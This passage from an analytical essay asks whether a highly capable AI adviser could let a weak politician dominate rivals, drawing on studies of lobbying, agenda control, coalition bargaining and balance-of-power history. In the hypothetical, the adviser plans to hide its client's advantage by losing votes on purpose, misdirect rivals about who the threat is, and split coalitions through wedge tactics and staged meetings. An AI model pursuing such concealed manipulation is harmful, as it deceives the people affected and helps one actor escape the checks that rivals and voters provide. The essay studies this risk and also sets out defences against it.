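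These findings are evidence against the idea that advice alone could win most of what lobbyists win, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear, because pay depends on scarcity as well as usefulness. Washington has many people who understand health policy and very few who used to run a particular senator's office. The low premium for ordinary expertise is therefore weak evidence of what clients would pay for expertise far beyond anyone else's.

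Part of a contact's value is knowledge of the politician. A former aide knows which arguments bore the senator, which donors he fears, and when to ask him for something. This knowledge loses its value when the senator retires, so some of the 24% is payment for information that a good adviser might work out from his record. The rest is payment for his trust. Dekker can earn her colleagues' trust over the years, but her adviser can't provide it on the morning of a vote.

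### Details that few people watch

Tax law offers many chances to win small but valuable concessions. In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) examined all American firms with public financial statements and found that firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates the next. They estimated that a 1% increase in lobbying spending lowered the average lobbying firm's rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

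The estimate can't hold for large increases in spending. If it did, a firm that spent 30% more on lobbying would cut its tax rate by 15 to 48 percentage points, when the main federal rate was 35%. Firms may also lobby harder in years when they already expect a tax break. But the general finding is plausible, partly because the total cost to the government appeared modest, and a tax break that saves one firm a lot of money may cost each taxpayer too little to notice.

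Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, finds that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the average return was over 130%. She collected all the federal energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress, along with the energy industry's lobbying, and modelled lobbying as a game in which each firm chooses how much to spend.

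High returns on lobbying are weak evidence that better advice would bring political control, because lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a policy would be worth $1 billion to a firm, and $200,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by a twentieth of a percentage point. The firm gains $500,000 on average, a 150% return after subtracting the cost, but the lobbying makes the difference only once in 2,000 such attempts. That return would please an investor with many such bets, but Dekker can't run a government on a one-in-2,000 chance of getting her way.

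In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang measured only whether policies became law, which leaves open how far lobbying changes what bills contain or keeps proposals off the agenda. Researchers also see only part of the lobbying that takes place, because many lobbyists break the disclosure rules. Cunningham (2025) found that on average only 68.4% of reports on tax lobbying complied fully. The share fell from almost 90% in 2008 to below 50% in 2017, then recovered to about 60% by 2019.

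Advice may help most with details like these. Finding the one definition in a 900-page bill that determines who gets a grant takes patience and legal knowledge, which an AI has in plenty. Dekker could then propose a change of six words without having to charm anybody. But her rivals can have an AI read every amendment overnight and list who would gain from it, and if they do, far fewer details will go unwatched. Winning on details also adds little to her power, since a grant for rural stations may please her voters but gives her no more seats.

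### Changing a law's direction

Journalists and researchers usually hear about lobbying when it has worked or caused a scandal. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner and colleagues drew lobbyists from official disclosure reports and asked them to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers could charge in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

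The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side", even if the members never spoke to one another, and found 214 sides. On most issues, policy changed little. Chicago Reference's summary of the book says that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Wanting to keep the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

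Even 5% is enough to matter. If half of all sides succeed and half are richer than the typical side, 5% means that the richer sides succeed about 61% of the time and the poorer sides 39%. A similar edge gave Dekker a 75% chance of winning the majority in the earlier example of eleven evenly matched contests.

Money may also matter more than this comparison can show. Baumgartner and colleagues note that earlier rounds of policymaking settled many issues, so a rich group may be defending a law it won years ago. A Cato Institute review of their book adds that money ensures a group can take part in policymaking, while the concerns of the poor hardly reach Congress. Heavy spending on one side also often brings out opponents on the other, which would weaken the correlation between money and success even if each dollar had some effect.

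The last of these should worry Dekker most, because opponents can respond to skill as well as money. A clever campaign for her housing bill could alarm landlords who had been ignoring it. She would have better prospects opposing a bill. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on a climate bill that the US Congress considered in 2009 and never passed. The research found that lobbying by firms expecting to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms expecting to gain. An adviser that was very good at blocking bills could make Dekker hard to ignore, but she would still need other people's votes to pass alternatives.

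Baumgartner and colleagues consider allies in government perhaps the most valuable resource. About 40% of the advocates they identified were themselves government officials. One lobbyist described starting a campaign with 131 firm supporters in the House, 223 firm opponents and 81 members in between. Winning over all 81 would still have left the campaign six votes short of a majority. Another lobbyist described exchanging information every day with friendly legislators about which members were wavering and which arguments to use with them.

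Dekker's adviser could keep such a list more accurately than any lobbyist. In the campaign with 131 supporters, it could have warned at the start that persuading the undecided would not be enough, and looked for the six opponents with the most reason to switch. But other members of Congress did much of the persuading because they already believed in the cause.

### Whose wishes become policy

Researchers have also studied the broader question of who gets what they want from government, whatever the method. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about. For each one, they estimated support among people at middle incomes and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against it. They then calculated how well each group's preferences predicted the policy outcome,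 holding the other groups' preferences constant. Affluent people and organised groups appeared to have substantial influence, and average citizens almost none.

Critics dispute how to interpret these numbers. Affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, so the calculation depends on the few cases where they disagree. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to argue that the method badly underestimates the influence of average citizens.

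Gilens (2015) answered another critic, the political scientist Peter Enns, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, arguing that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but largely because richer people want it too. If so, ordinary citizens would have no protection when the two groups disagreed. He added that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this finding came from only 5.1% of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate would have changed about 20 policies in more than two decades. Gilens's worry is reasonable, but 20 policies are too few to estimate how often it comes true.

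The dispute continues. In *How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, Enns (2026) argues that people at the 90th percentile of income can't represent the very rich, because the two groups hold different opinions. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether readers had always taken headlines about politicians listening to the rich to mean that politicians listen to them more than to others. Gelman agreed that other voters also have influence, and mentioned that Andrew Cuomo lost the New York mayoral election despite having wealthy backers.

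The critics' objection also applies to lobbying. A group that gets its way may have caused the decision, or it may have wanted what officials were going to do anyway. Even proof that organised groups have influence would not show whether it comes from money, contacts, members or good advice, and Dekker's adviser could supply only the advice.

### Expensive defeats

Heavy campaign spending can fail badly. Tom Steyer, a billionaire, spent over $200 million on his campaign for governor of California but did not advance from the June 2026 primary to the general election, according to Fox News' *Billionare Tom Steyer ends California governor campaign* (2026).

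Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a law regulating AI, ran for Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group funded by investors in OpenAI had spent $7.6 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic responded by spending more than $10 million supporting him. Despite this larger sum, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, as Strauss (2026) reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores*.

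Other spenders did better. Rivano Barros and Waldron found in *Billionaires failed to win the governor’s mansion* (2026) that billionaires won their contests in San Francisco that same month. Technology companies' political groups also won most of their California races in November, but they mostly backed Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). In some of the other races, the money became an issue. Backing likely winners makes a donor look powerful, and an adviser with a record of good results could look powerful for the same reason.

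### AI in the lobbying business

Lobbyists have begun to use AI, though the published examples are modest. *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026), a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, promotes a tool for writing the weekly reports that lobbying firms send to clients. The tool saves staff time, which they might use to see more officials, but this isn't evidence that AI improves their judgment about whom to see.

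The companies that make the best AI systems are spending more on human lobbyists. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report on figures in the *Financial Times*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported another jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible further regulation.

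If advice could replace contacts, these companies would be the first to know, and they could get the advice almost free. Their spending on lobbying suggests that it can't yet. Advice may make contacts more valuable, since a lobbyist with a better plan gets more out of each meeting. The companies also have much more at stake in Washington than they did a year ago, which would be reason enough to hire more lobbyists no matter how good their own systems were.

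## How an agenda-setter can steer a majority

An *agenda-setter*, who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order, can sometimes change which law legislators pass without changing anyone's mind. This is the strongest theoretical argument that someone can win by cleverness alone.

Suppose three party leaders, Dekker, Holt and Lotte Maes, have to divide a budget of 100 points among their parties. Any two of them have a majority, and Dekker decides what they vote on. In each vote, they choose between the current division and a new one, and each leader votes for whichever gives their own party more.

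| | Dekker | Holt | Maes | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First vote | 0 | 50 | 50 | Holt and Maes |
| Second vote | 49 | 51 | 0 | Dekker and Holt |
| Third vote | 99 | 0 | 1 | Dekker and Maes |

Dekker ends up with almost everything, although each change had the support of two of the three leaders. Holt and Maes would both prefer the starting division to the final one, so a fourth vote could restore it. This is a *majority cycle*, a set of options in which each one loses a majority vote to another. The result depends on when the voting stops, and Dekker would stop it after the third vote.

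### McKelvey's theorem

Whenever three parties divide money, some pair of them could gain at the expense of the third, so cycles are easy to find. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that majority votes on policy can cycle in the same way. Policies can be drawn as points on a map, with the tax rate on one axis and defence spending on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. Unless some policy can survive a vote against every other, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other. With two or more issues, such a policy almost never exists, because voters' favourite points would have to balance almost perfectly around it.

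An agenda-setter could therefore lead a majority from any policy to any other through a series of votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. The votes can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions for this. The agenda-setter has to know what every voter wants. Voters have to act on even tiny differences between two options, without colluding or thinking about later votes. The existing policy has to be voted on first. British and American procedure normally puts it last, so the final proposal has to beat it directly. The agenda-setter must also be free to make as many proposals as she likes, however much they differ.

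An adviser could help Dekker a great deal with the first requirement by working out members' preferences from their votes and speeches. It could also search for a chain of votes far faster than any party manager. But it couldn't make members care about a difference they barely notice or change the order of voting.

Even when the requirements hold, the chain may be too long to be practical. Feld and colleagues measure its length using a circle called the *yolk*. They take every line across the map that has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches all these lines, and its centre is roughly the centre of opinion.

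If the yolk has radius *r*, each vote can move policy at most 2*r* further from the centre. With a radius of 1, moving policy from the centre to a point 10 units away takes at least five votes, and the proposals have to make large jumps back and forth across the map. If the rules forbid jumps of more than six units, a single vote can move policy from 10 units out to only about 10.6. Moving inward is much easier, because the agenda-setter can reach any more central policy in at most two votes.

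Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most legislatures. If they are right, a brilliant agenda-setter could choose among moderate policies but would struggle to pass extreme ones.

### Winning by changing the choice

The political scientist William Riker thought agenda control was part of a broader skill, which he called *heresthetic*. A heresthetician wins by restructuring the choice people face instead of changing what they want. She might invent a new option or bring in an issue that divides her opponents.

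Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, applied the idea to the 1787 convention that wrote the American constitution. The original plan had the national legislature choose the president, and the delegates adopted it three times. But the plan's opponents kept inventing alternatives, and near the end of the summer the convention adopted one in which electors would choose the president and each state legislature would decide how to choose its state's electors.

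*The art of political manipulation* (Riker, 1986) tells twelve stories of political strategy. In the best known, Abraham Lincoln outmanoeuvred Stephen Douglas, his opponent in the 1858 Senate race. At a debate in Freeport, Illinois, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood. Douglas would offend voters in Illinois if he said no, and Southern Democrats, who believed the Supreme Court had settled the matter in favour of slaveholders, if he said yes.

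Douglas said yes, arguing that a territory could keep slavery out by refusing to pass the local laws that protected it. He kept his Senate seat. House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, repeats the traditional account that his answer further alienated southern Democrats. The party split in 1860, and Lincoln became president.

Historians have raised serious objections to the idea that Lincoln planned this. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858* collects several of them. The biographer Benjamin Thomas pointed out that Douglas had already given the same answer several times and that the South knew his position. Don Fehrenbacher found that Lincoln had raised the question himself in Chicago, six weeks before the debates began. Lincoln supposedly told worried friends that he was "after larger game", meaning the presidency, but his law partner William Herndon, who passed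 on the story, doubted that Lincoln had used those words.

Lincoln probably exploited a division among the Democrats, but he didn't create it, and the evidence that he foresaw the result two years ahead is weak. Riker also chose his stories knowing how they ended, which makes it easy to mistake luck for strategy. Critics have also disputed the voting cycles he claimed to find. *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), a review of books about his ideas, describes Gerry Mackie as an enemy of Riker. Mackie argued that Riker had misread the congressional record of the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 attempt to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and that a correct reading shows no cycle.

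The convention is the better example for Dekker because her adviser, like the delegates, could spend all summer inventing alternatives to a bill without having to predict an election two years away.

### What the right to propose is worth

An agenda-setter can profit without any voting cycle or trick. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled a legislature of *n* members who divide a budget by majority vote. In each round, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal, and all members are equally likely to be chosen. In the simplest version, the others must accept or reject the proposal as it stands (a *closed rule*). If they reject it, a new random draw picks the next proposer, and the delay multiplies the budget's value by the discount factor *δ*.

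A member who helps to reject a proposal goes into the next round in the same position as everyone else. She can expect an average share of 1/*n*, which is worth *δ*/*n* today, so she will accept that much. The proposer has to buy (*n* − 1)/2 votes at this price and keeps

1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With three patient members (*δ* = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds, one partner gets a third, and the other member gets nothing. With 101 patient members, the proposer still keeps just over half.

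If Dekker makes the first proposal, she therefore gets 67 points instead of the 33 she could expect before the proposer was chosen at random. Holt, or a far less talented politician, would get the same in her place. An adviser could keep Dekker from offering Holt more than necessary. If she would otherwise have offered 45 points, good advice would save her about 12, which is much less than the 33 or so she gains from the right to propose.

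The proposer seeks only as many votes as she needs. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), Riker similarly predicted that politicians dividing a fixed prize will form coalitions just large enough to win, because every unnecessary partner wants a share. A *minimal winning coalition* is one that would lose its majority if any member left. Suppose Holt has 60 seats, Maes 59 and Dekker 31, and coalition partners divide the ministries in proportion to their seats. Maes would get about half of the ministries in a coalition with Holt, but about two thirds in one with Dekker. Having fewer seats can therefore make Dekker a more attractive partner, regardless of what her adviser tells her to say.

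People give the proposer less than the model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that partners refused small shares they should have accepted in theory. In experiments by Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), proposers got more than their partners whether or not others could amend the proposal. When others could amend it, the shares were more equal and agreement took longer.

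The proposer's advantage seems weaker still in actual governments. Studies of European coalitions have generally found that parties receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute, a pattern known as Gamson's Law. The party that leads the talks gets little or no bonus. Counting ministries may miss some of its advantage, since the prime minister's office is worth more than most other posts. But if Dekker and Holt followed the pattern, she would get about 34% of the ministries whichever of them led the talks, because she has 31 of their 91 seats. Proposing would then benefit her mainly by guaranteeing her a place in the coalition.

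### Voters who look ahead

Dekker's three-vote plan depends on the others not foreseeing its outcome. Suppose she has to announce all three proposals in advance. After the first vote, Holt and Maes have 50 points each. If they accept the second proposal, the third will leave Holt with nothing and Maes with 1. If they refuse it, they can refuse the third as well and keep their 50. So they both refuse, and Dekker, who gave up her 34 points to start the plan, is left with none.

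Foresight protects them less if Dekker can choose each proposal as she goes along. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of agenda control when voting has to end after a known number of rounds. Suppose the budget has to pass by midnight, there is time for two more votes, and Holt and Maes still have 50 points each. Suppose also that everyone expects Dekker to choose Holt if she needs a partner in the last vote.

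Dekker again proposes 49 points for herself, 51 for Holt and nothing for Maes. If Maes and Holt reject this, Dekker will propose it again in the last vote. Holt will then accept it, because 51 is better than 50, and Maes will get nothing. If Maes votes for it now, Dekker will use the last vote to take Holt's 51 points and will give Maes 1 point for her support. Maes can see this, so she votes for the proposal, even though it takes away her 50 points. Holt votes against it, although it appears to give him more, because he would lose his 51 points in the last vote.

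Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda-setter in this position gets her favourite outcome, or very nearly, if there are enough rounds and the issue is *manipulable*. An issue is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Dividing money meets this condition, and so does almost any dispute over three or more separate issues. Adding local spending projects to a bill can make it manipulable too. Three rounds are enough when a simple majority decides how to divide money.

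An adviser could tell Dekker which issue to add to a bill and how many votes to leave before the deadline. It could also warn her that she needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues show that if the talks can go on indefinitely, she does no better than with a single proposal and may do worse. Holt would turn down her 51 points because he would expect her to reopen the division as soon as he accepted.

The result also depends on Maes being sure that Dekker would choose Holt. If Maes thought she had an even chance of being the partner in the last vote, she could expect 25.5 points by refusing, and she would not settle for 1. Holt and Maes could also agree to reject every proposal and keep 50 each. Dekker could try to tempt Holt in the last vote, but if he valued the trust he would lose by breaking his word at 20 points, she would have to offer him more than 70 and keep less than 30. Ali and colleagues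 leave open how far such voting blocs would weaken an agenda-setter. Holt and Maes could think of forming one without a superhuman adviser, but they would need some reason to trust each other.

### Who gets to set the agenda

Parliaments limit what any one person can put to a vote. Many give each subject to a separate committee, which makes it harder to trade a tax rate for a hospital in a single proposal. This arrangement gives committee chairs some power. Ali and colleagues cite research by Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy.

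But the rest of the legislature can resist an agenda-setter. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argue that the rights to block and to propose bills are not enough to explain committees' power. In the American Congress, other members can force a bill out of a committee with a discharge petition, and they can amend what the committee proposes. An adviser might find a gap in such rules or predict which amendments would pass, but it can't take away the other members' right to offer them.

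Dekker also has to become the agenda-setter, and the people best placed to do that usually have a majority already. In many countries, the head of state or parliament decides who leads coalition talks, and the largest party often has the best claim. Dekker has 31 seats. Cox and McCubbins's *Legislative Leviathan* describes majority parties in the American House of Representatives as cartels that seize the power to make the rules.

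Advice could still help Dekker ask for the right job. Holt and Maes may each prefer a small party to the other as chair of the budget committee, and they may not realise how valuable the chair is when a deadline is close. At the start of the coalition talks, Dekker's adviser told her not to mention that committee until the second day. But if she gets the chair and uses it to take 99 points out of 100, Holt and Maes have the votes to give it to somebody else the following year.

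## Why rivals combine against a steady winner, and when they fail to

Holt and Maes might vote together to remove Dekker from the budget committee, or each might try to become her favourite partner. Voting together would be *balancing*, which means joining with others, or building up one's own strength, against an actor who seems too strong or threatening. Trying to become her partner would be *bandwagoning*, which means siding with the stronger or winning actor. Dekker can keep winning for years only if enough of her rivals bandwagon or do nothing.

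### Whether rivals react to power or to threat

Both terms come from the study of states, which have no government above them to protect the weak from the strong. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when one state looks likely to dominate, the others balance against it by forming alliances, arming themselves or copying its methods. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) quotes his claim that this has happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

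Power in this theory means material resources, such as soldiers, territory and money. Dekker's rivals would therefore have little reason to react while she had 31 seats and an ordinary budget, however many arguments she won. They would react once her victories brought her more seats or ministries, by which time she would be harder to stop.

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) amends the theory by arguing that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends not only on its strength but also on how close it is, how well it can attack, and what others think it intends. This version fits Dekker better. She competes for the same voters as her rivals, and her list of nine waverers is a means of attack. If other leaders decide that she wants to break up their parties, they have a reason to combine against her even though her own party has not grown.

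Walt's version also gives Dekker's adviser more to do, because Dekker can change what people think of her intentions without giving up any seats. But Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, points out that the difference between power and threat disappears if powerful states expand whenever they get the chance. Party leaders may well assume this of one another, in which case modest speeches won't reassure them much.

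Leaders often misjudge how others will react to them. Before the First World War, German leaders dismissed the possibility that Russia would align with France and then Britain, and their own actions helped produce both agreements. Japan's leaders expected their pact with Germany and Italy to deter the United States, but it made the Americans resist more firmly. An adviser could be very valuable just by preventing such mistakes.

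Walt found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, and that foreign aid alone seldom won loyal allies. This is discouraging for a politician who hopes to keep her rivals friendly with small favours. But second-rank powers may also join a rising state to gain something for themselves. Kaufman and colleagues call this "bandwagoning for profit", after the political scientist Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

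Rivals can also resist without a formal alliance. Some scholars call milder measures to restrain a dominant state *soft balancing*, and they applied the term to other countries' resistance to American policy in the early 2000s. According to Kaufman and colleagues, two critics, Lieber and Alexander, objected that this behaviour was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction".

The critics have a point, because a theory that counts every disagreement as balancing can never be proved wrong. The problem is worse in a parliament, where parties oppose one another every day. A stricter test would be whether Dekker's rivals turn down deals they would accept from anyone else, and whether they do so more often as she keeps winning.

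### How often rivals have combined

Theorists developed the idea of the balance of power from modern European history, which therefore can't show that the idea holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested it on other evidence. A book by Kaufman and colleagues from the same research covers eight cases, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India and the Americas before and after Columbus. In case after case, one state ended up dominating the others.

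Kaufman and colleagues offer several reasons why states fail to combine against a conqueror. Every threatened state benefits when somebody stops the conqueror, so each would like the others to do the fighting. Governments may also be unsure which of several ambitious states is the real danger. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva summary of a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out strong versions of the theory, though perhaps not a weak one.

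These cases show that rivals often fail to combine, but the states that came to dominate had armies and land, so the cases don't show that a weak actor could exploit that failure by talking. Qin, in the west of ancient China, is the most useful case for judging Dekker's chances because it began weaker than its main rivals and worked hard to divide them.

For three centuries, alliances and wars stopped one would-be conqueror after another, but Qin had conquered all the other states by 221 BCE. Hui counts 51 wars involving great powers that Qin started after 356 BCE, of which it won 47. Its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise. Meanwhile, its six main targets kept attacking one another.

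In 312 BCE Qin faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, the two strongest states of the time. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi (a *li* is about half a kilometre). Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice without proper planning. Qi did not help, and Chu lost 600 *li* and two cities. In 247 BCE an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

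Qin gained a great deal from a lie and a rumour, but only because it had an army ready to take advantage. Hui considers domestic reforms the most important part of a strategy like Qin's. Qin introduced universal conscription, taxed almost everything its people produced above subsistence, and rewarded victorious soldiers with land. Its history is good evidence that a clever actor can keep its rivals divided for more than a century, but it gives little reason to think that cleverness alone would have been enough.

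Small groups whose members all know one another may be better at combining. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherer bands are often egalitarian because their members dislike being dominated and act together against anyone who tries it. He called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* quotes him as writing that "the rank and file itself manages to dominate". American Scientist's review of his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* mentions examples from the Arctic, Australia and Africa.

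According to course notes from SIUE, an American university, the punishments escalate from cool greetings and ridicule through disobedience and ostracism to desertion, expulsion and execution. These groups recognise differences in skill, and successful people do become leaders, but the others expect them to be generous and modest and not to give orders. Dekker's colleagues might similarly admire her judgment and still punish her for acting as if it put her in charge.

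Some early societies did not keep their leaders in check. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast. Its title suggests that unequal influence can also arise without coercion, when people willingly follow someone they admire. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* notes that hierarchy can also help a group coordinate. A party that undermined every successful politician would therefore have trouble getting anything done.

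### One leader against seven rivals

Suppose Dekker's party grows to 30 seats in a parliament of 100, and seven rival parties have 10 each. A majority is 51, and the parties in government divide ministries and spending worth 100 points. Dekker needs three partners, because two would give her only half the seats. Her rivals need six of their seven parties to govern without her, but only five to stop her from governing.

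If six rivals govern together and share equally, each gets 16.7 points. Dekker has to offer three of them slightly more than that each, or about 50 points in all, which leaves about 50 for her. She gets half the points with 30% of the seats because she needs fewer partners than her rivals do, so a much less able leader of the same party could get the same share.

If the rivals believe that Dekker will later use the office to take voters from any party that puts her in it, each partner will want compensation in advance.

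| Later loss a partner expects | Price of each partner | What Dekker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 35 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 15 | 31.7 | 5 |

For every point that each partner expects to lose, Dekker has to give up three, because she has to compensate three partners. A reputation for always coming out ahead could easily lose her more points than her adviser wins for her in negotiations. But these figures assume that the six rivals could form a government, which depends on several things going right for them.

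### Noticing the wins and finding who is behind them

Dekker's rivals first have to notice that she wins more often than she should. If her adviser raises her chance in evenly matched contests from 50% to 60%, a statistician would need about 150 contests to have an 80% chance of telling her record from luck at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it raises her chance to 70%, fewer than 40 would be enough. The adviser might therefore tell her to win slowly and to lose some votes she doesn't care about, which would hide her advantage, but only by reducing it.

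Politicians gossip, and three victories in a month may be enough to make them worry about a rival before they have statistical proof, even if she was only lucky.

They also have to identify which rival is the main threat. Until 284 BCE, Qi looked at least as dangerous to its neighbours as Qin did. An alliance then crushed Qi, and Qin was clearly the main threat, but by then the other states were much weaker. Dekker's adviser could use the same confusion by letting Holt announce their joint successes, so that the smaller parties worry about Holt instead of Dekker.

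Her rivals could respond by keeping a shared record of what each party gained from every deal, no matter who announced it. An AI could compile most of this record overnight from published agreements and votes. The record would miss private promises, and people can lose out in a deal without realising it, as the owners of weaker agents did in Anthropic's market experiment.

### Agreeing to pay the cost

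Suppose all seven rivals know that Dekker is the problem. Stopping her is worth 6 points to each of them, and refusing her offers costs each of them 2, so each gains 4 points if they all refuse. But five refusals are enough to stop her, so a party that quietly deals with her while the other six refuse gains the full 6. If three parties reason this way, only four refuse, and she gets her majority.

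The same reasoning can lower the prices in the table. A party that expects others to put Dekker in office anyway has no reason to demand compensation for the consequences, because it will suffer them whether or not it joins her.

Dekker could also keep her gains too small to be worth resisting. If she took only 2 points from each rival, they would lose as much by stopping her as by letting her take the points, and she would gain 14 points. This works well once, but if she comes back every year for another 2 points, rivals who look ahead will compare what they would lose by resisting with everything they expect her to take.

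In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) says states are *underbalancing* when they fail to see a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". In his 2006 book of the same name, he traces the failure to domestic politics and examines whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united, whether their society holds together, and whether the government is secure at home. His cases include Britain and France between the world wars.

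Political parties have similar weaknesses. A leader who is fighting off a challenge from her deputy will not want to spend time campaigning against Dekker. Dekker's adviser could notice the challenge early and time a bold move to coincide with it, without having to persuade anyone.

The rivals might make resistance easier by sharing the burden, for instance by promising a ministry to whichever party gives up most by refusing Dekker. They could also bring in somebody new, such as a new party or voters who usually stay at home. Kaufman and colleagues describe the theory that new powers, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly saved the balance of power in modern Europe by entering the contest from its edges.

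### Holding together

If each of the seven rivals has a 90% chance of staying loyal, independently of the others, at least six will hold together 85% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, this falls to 58%. An agreement just to keep Dekker out needs five loyal parties, so it would survive 97% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. Her rivals would therefore find it easier to refuse to deal with her than to govern together, but the country would still need a government.

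Dekker's obvious answer is a *wedge strategy*, an attempt to stop opponents from combining or to split them once they have. Yin (2025), in *Designing Wedge Strategies*, classes these as negotiation strategies, so they are a natural subject for Dekker's adviser. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the most important ones use *selective accommodation*, which means giving one possible opponent something it wants in order to isolate another. Germany did this with the Soviet Union in 1939 and kept it out of the opposing coalition for nearly two years. Britain tried it with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side.

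Crawford's *The Power to Divide* describes the process as a "bidding war" in which the divider needs *reward power*, or control over things the target values. Bidders may have to give up a lot. If Dekker governs with three partners, the four parties left out get nothing, so they might settle for 10 points each and offer 30 each to two of her partners. But she could then turn to three of those four, who have just shown they would accept 10.

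Of the bids Crawford lists that would suit Dekker, an endorsement would require the smallest concession. It means supporting the target's position in a dispute with its other possible allies. Dekker might back a coastal party on fishing quotas, which her own voters never think about. Her adviser could search years of debates for similar disputes. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* (Crawford and Vu, 2021) argues that arms-control talks can also divide allies by changing how much they trust one another. Other negotiations can do the same. If Dekker had a long private lunch with Maes, it could make Holt nervous even if the two women discussed nothing political.

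Splitting an alliance is difficult in practice. The American research organisation CNA (2022) examined six recent attempts by Russia or China to draw allies away from the United States. Only one included a clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than pressure, which sometimes backfired, as when Australia responded by moving closer to the United States.

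Six cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and a better strategist might have avoided the heavy-handed threats. But Russia and China had far more to offer than Dekker has. Izumikawa argues that dividers turn to coercion when they lack enough reward power, and notes a fair number of historical exceptions to the rule that rewards work better. Dekker has little to threaten anybody with, so she would have to find things she can easily give up that matter a great deal to someone else.

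Her rivals can prepare for this. CNA recommends deepening ties early, so that members lose more by leaving, and building links between institutions that will outlast a change of leader. It also reports Crawford's warning that NATO's unanimity rule is a weakness, because an opponent can block a decision by winning over a single member. If Dekker's seven rivals act only when all of them agree, she has seven chances to stop them. They would be safer with a rule that lets any five decide. They could also agree that nobody meets her alone. They would lose some good deals, but her adviser would lose the conversations it plans for.

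Rivals can also get their own advice. A good adviser could have told Chu's king to collect his 600 *li* before abandoning Qi. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, a 2008 mathematical model, supports the idea that greater intelligence helped early humans become more equal by making them better at attracting allies and building large coalitions.

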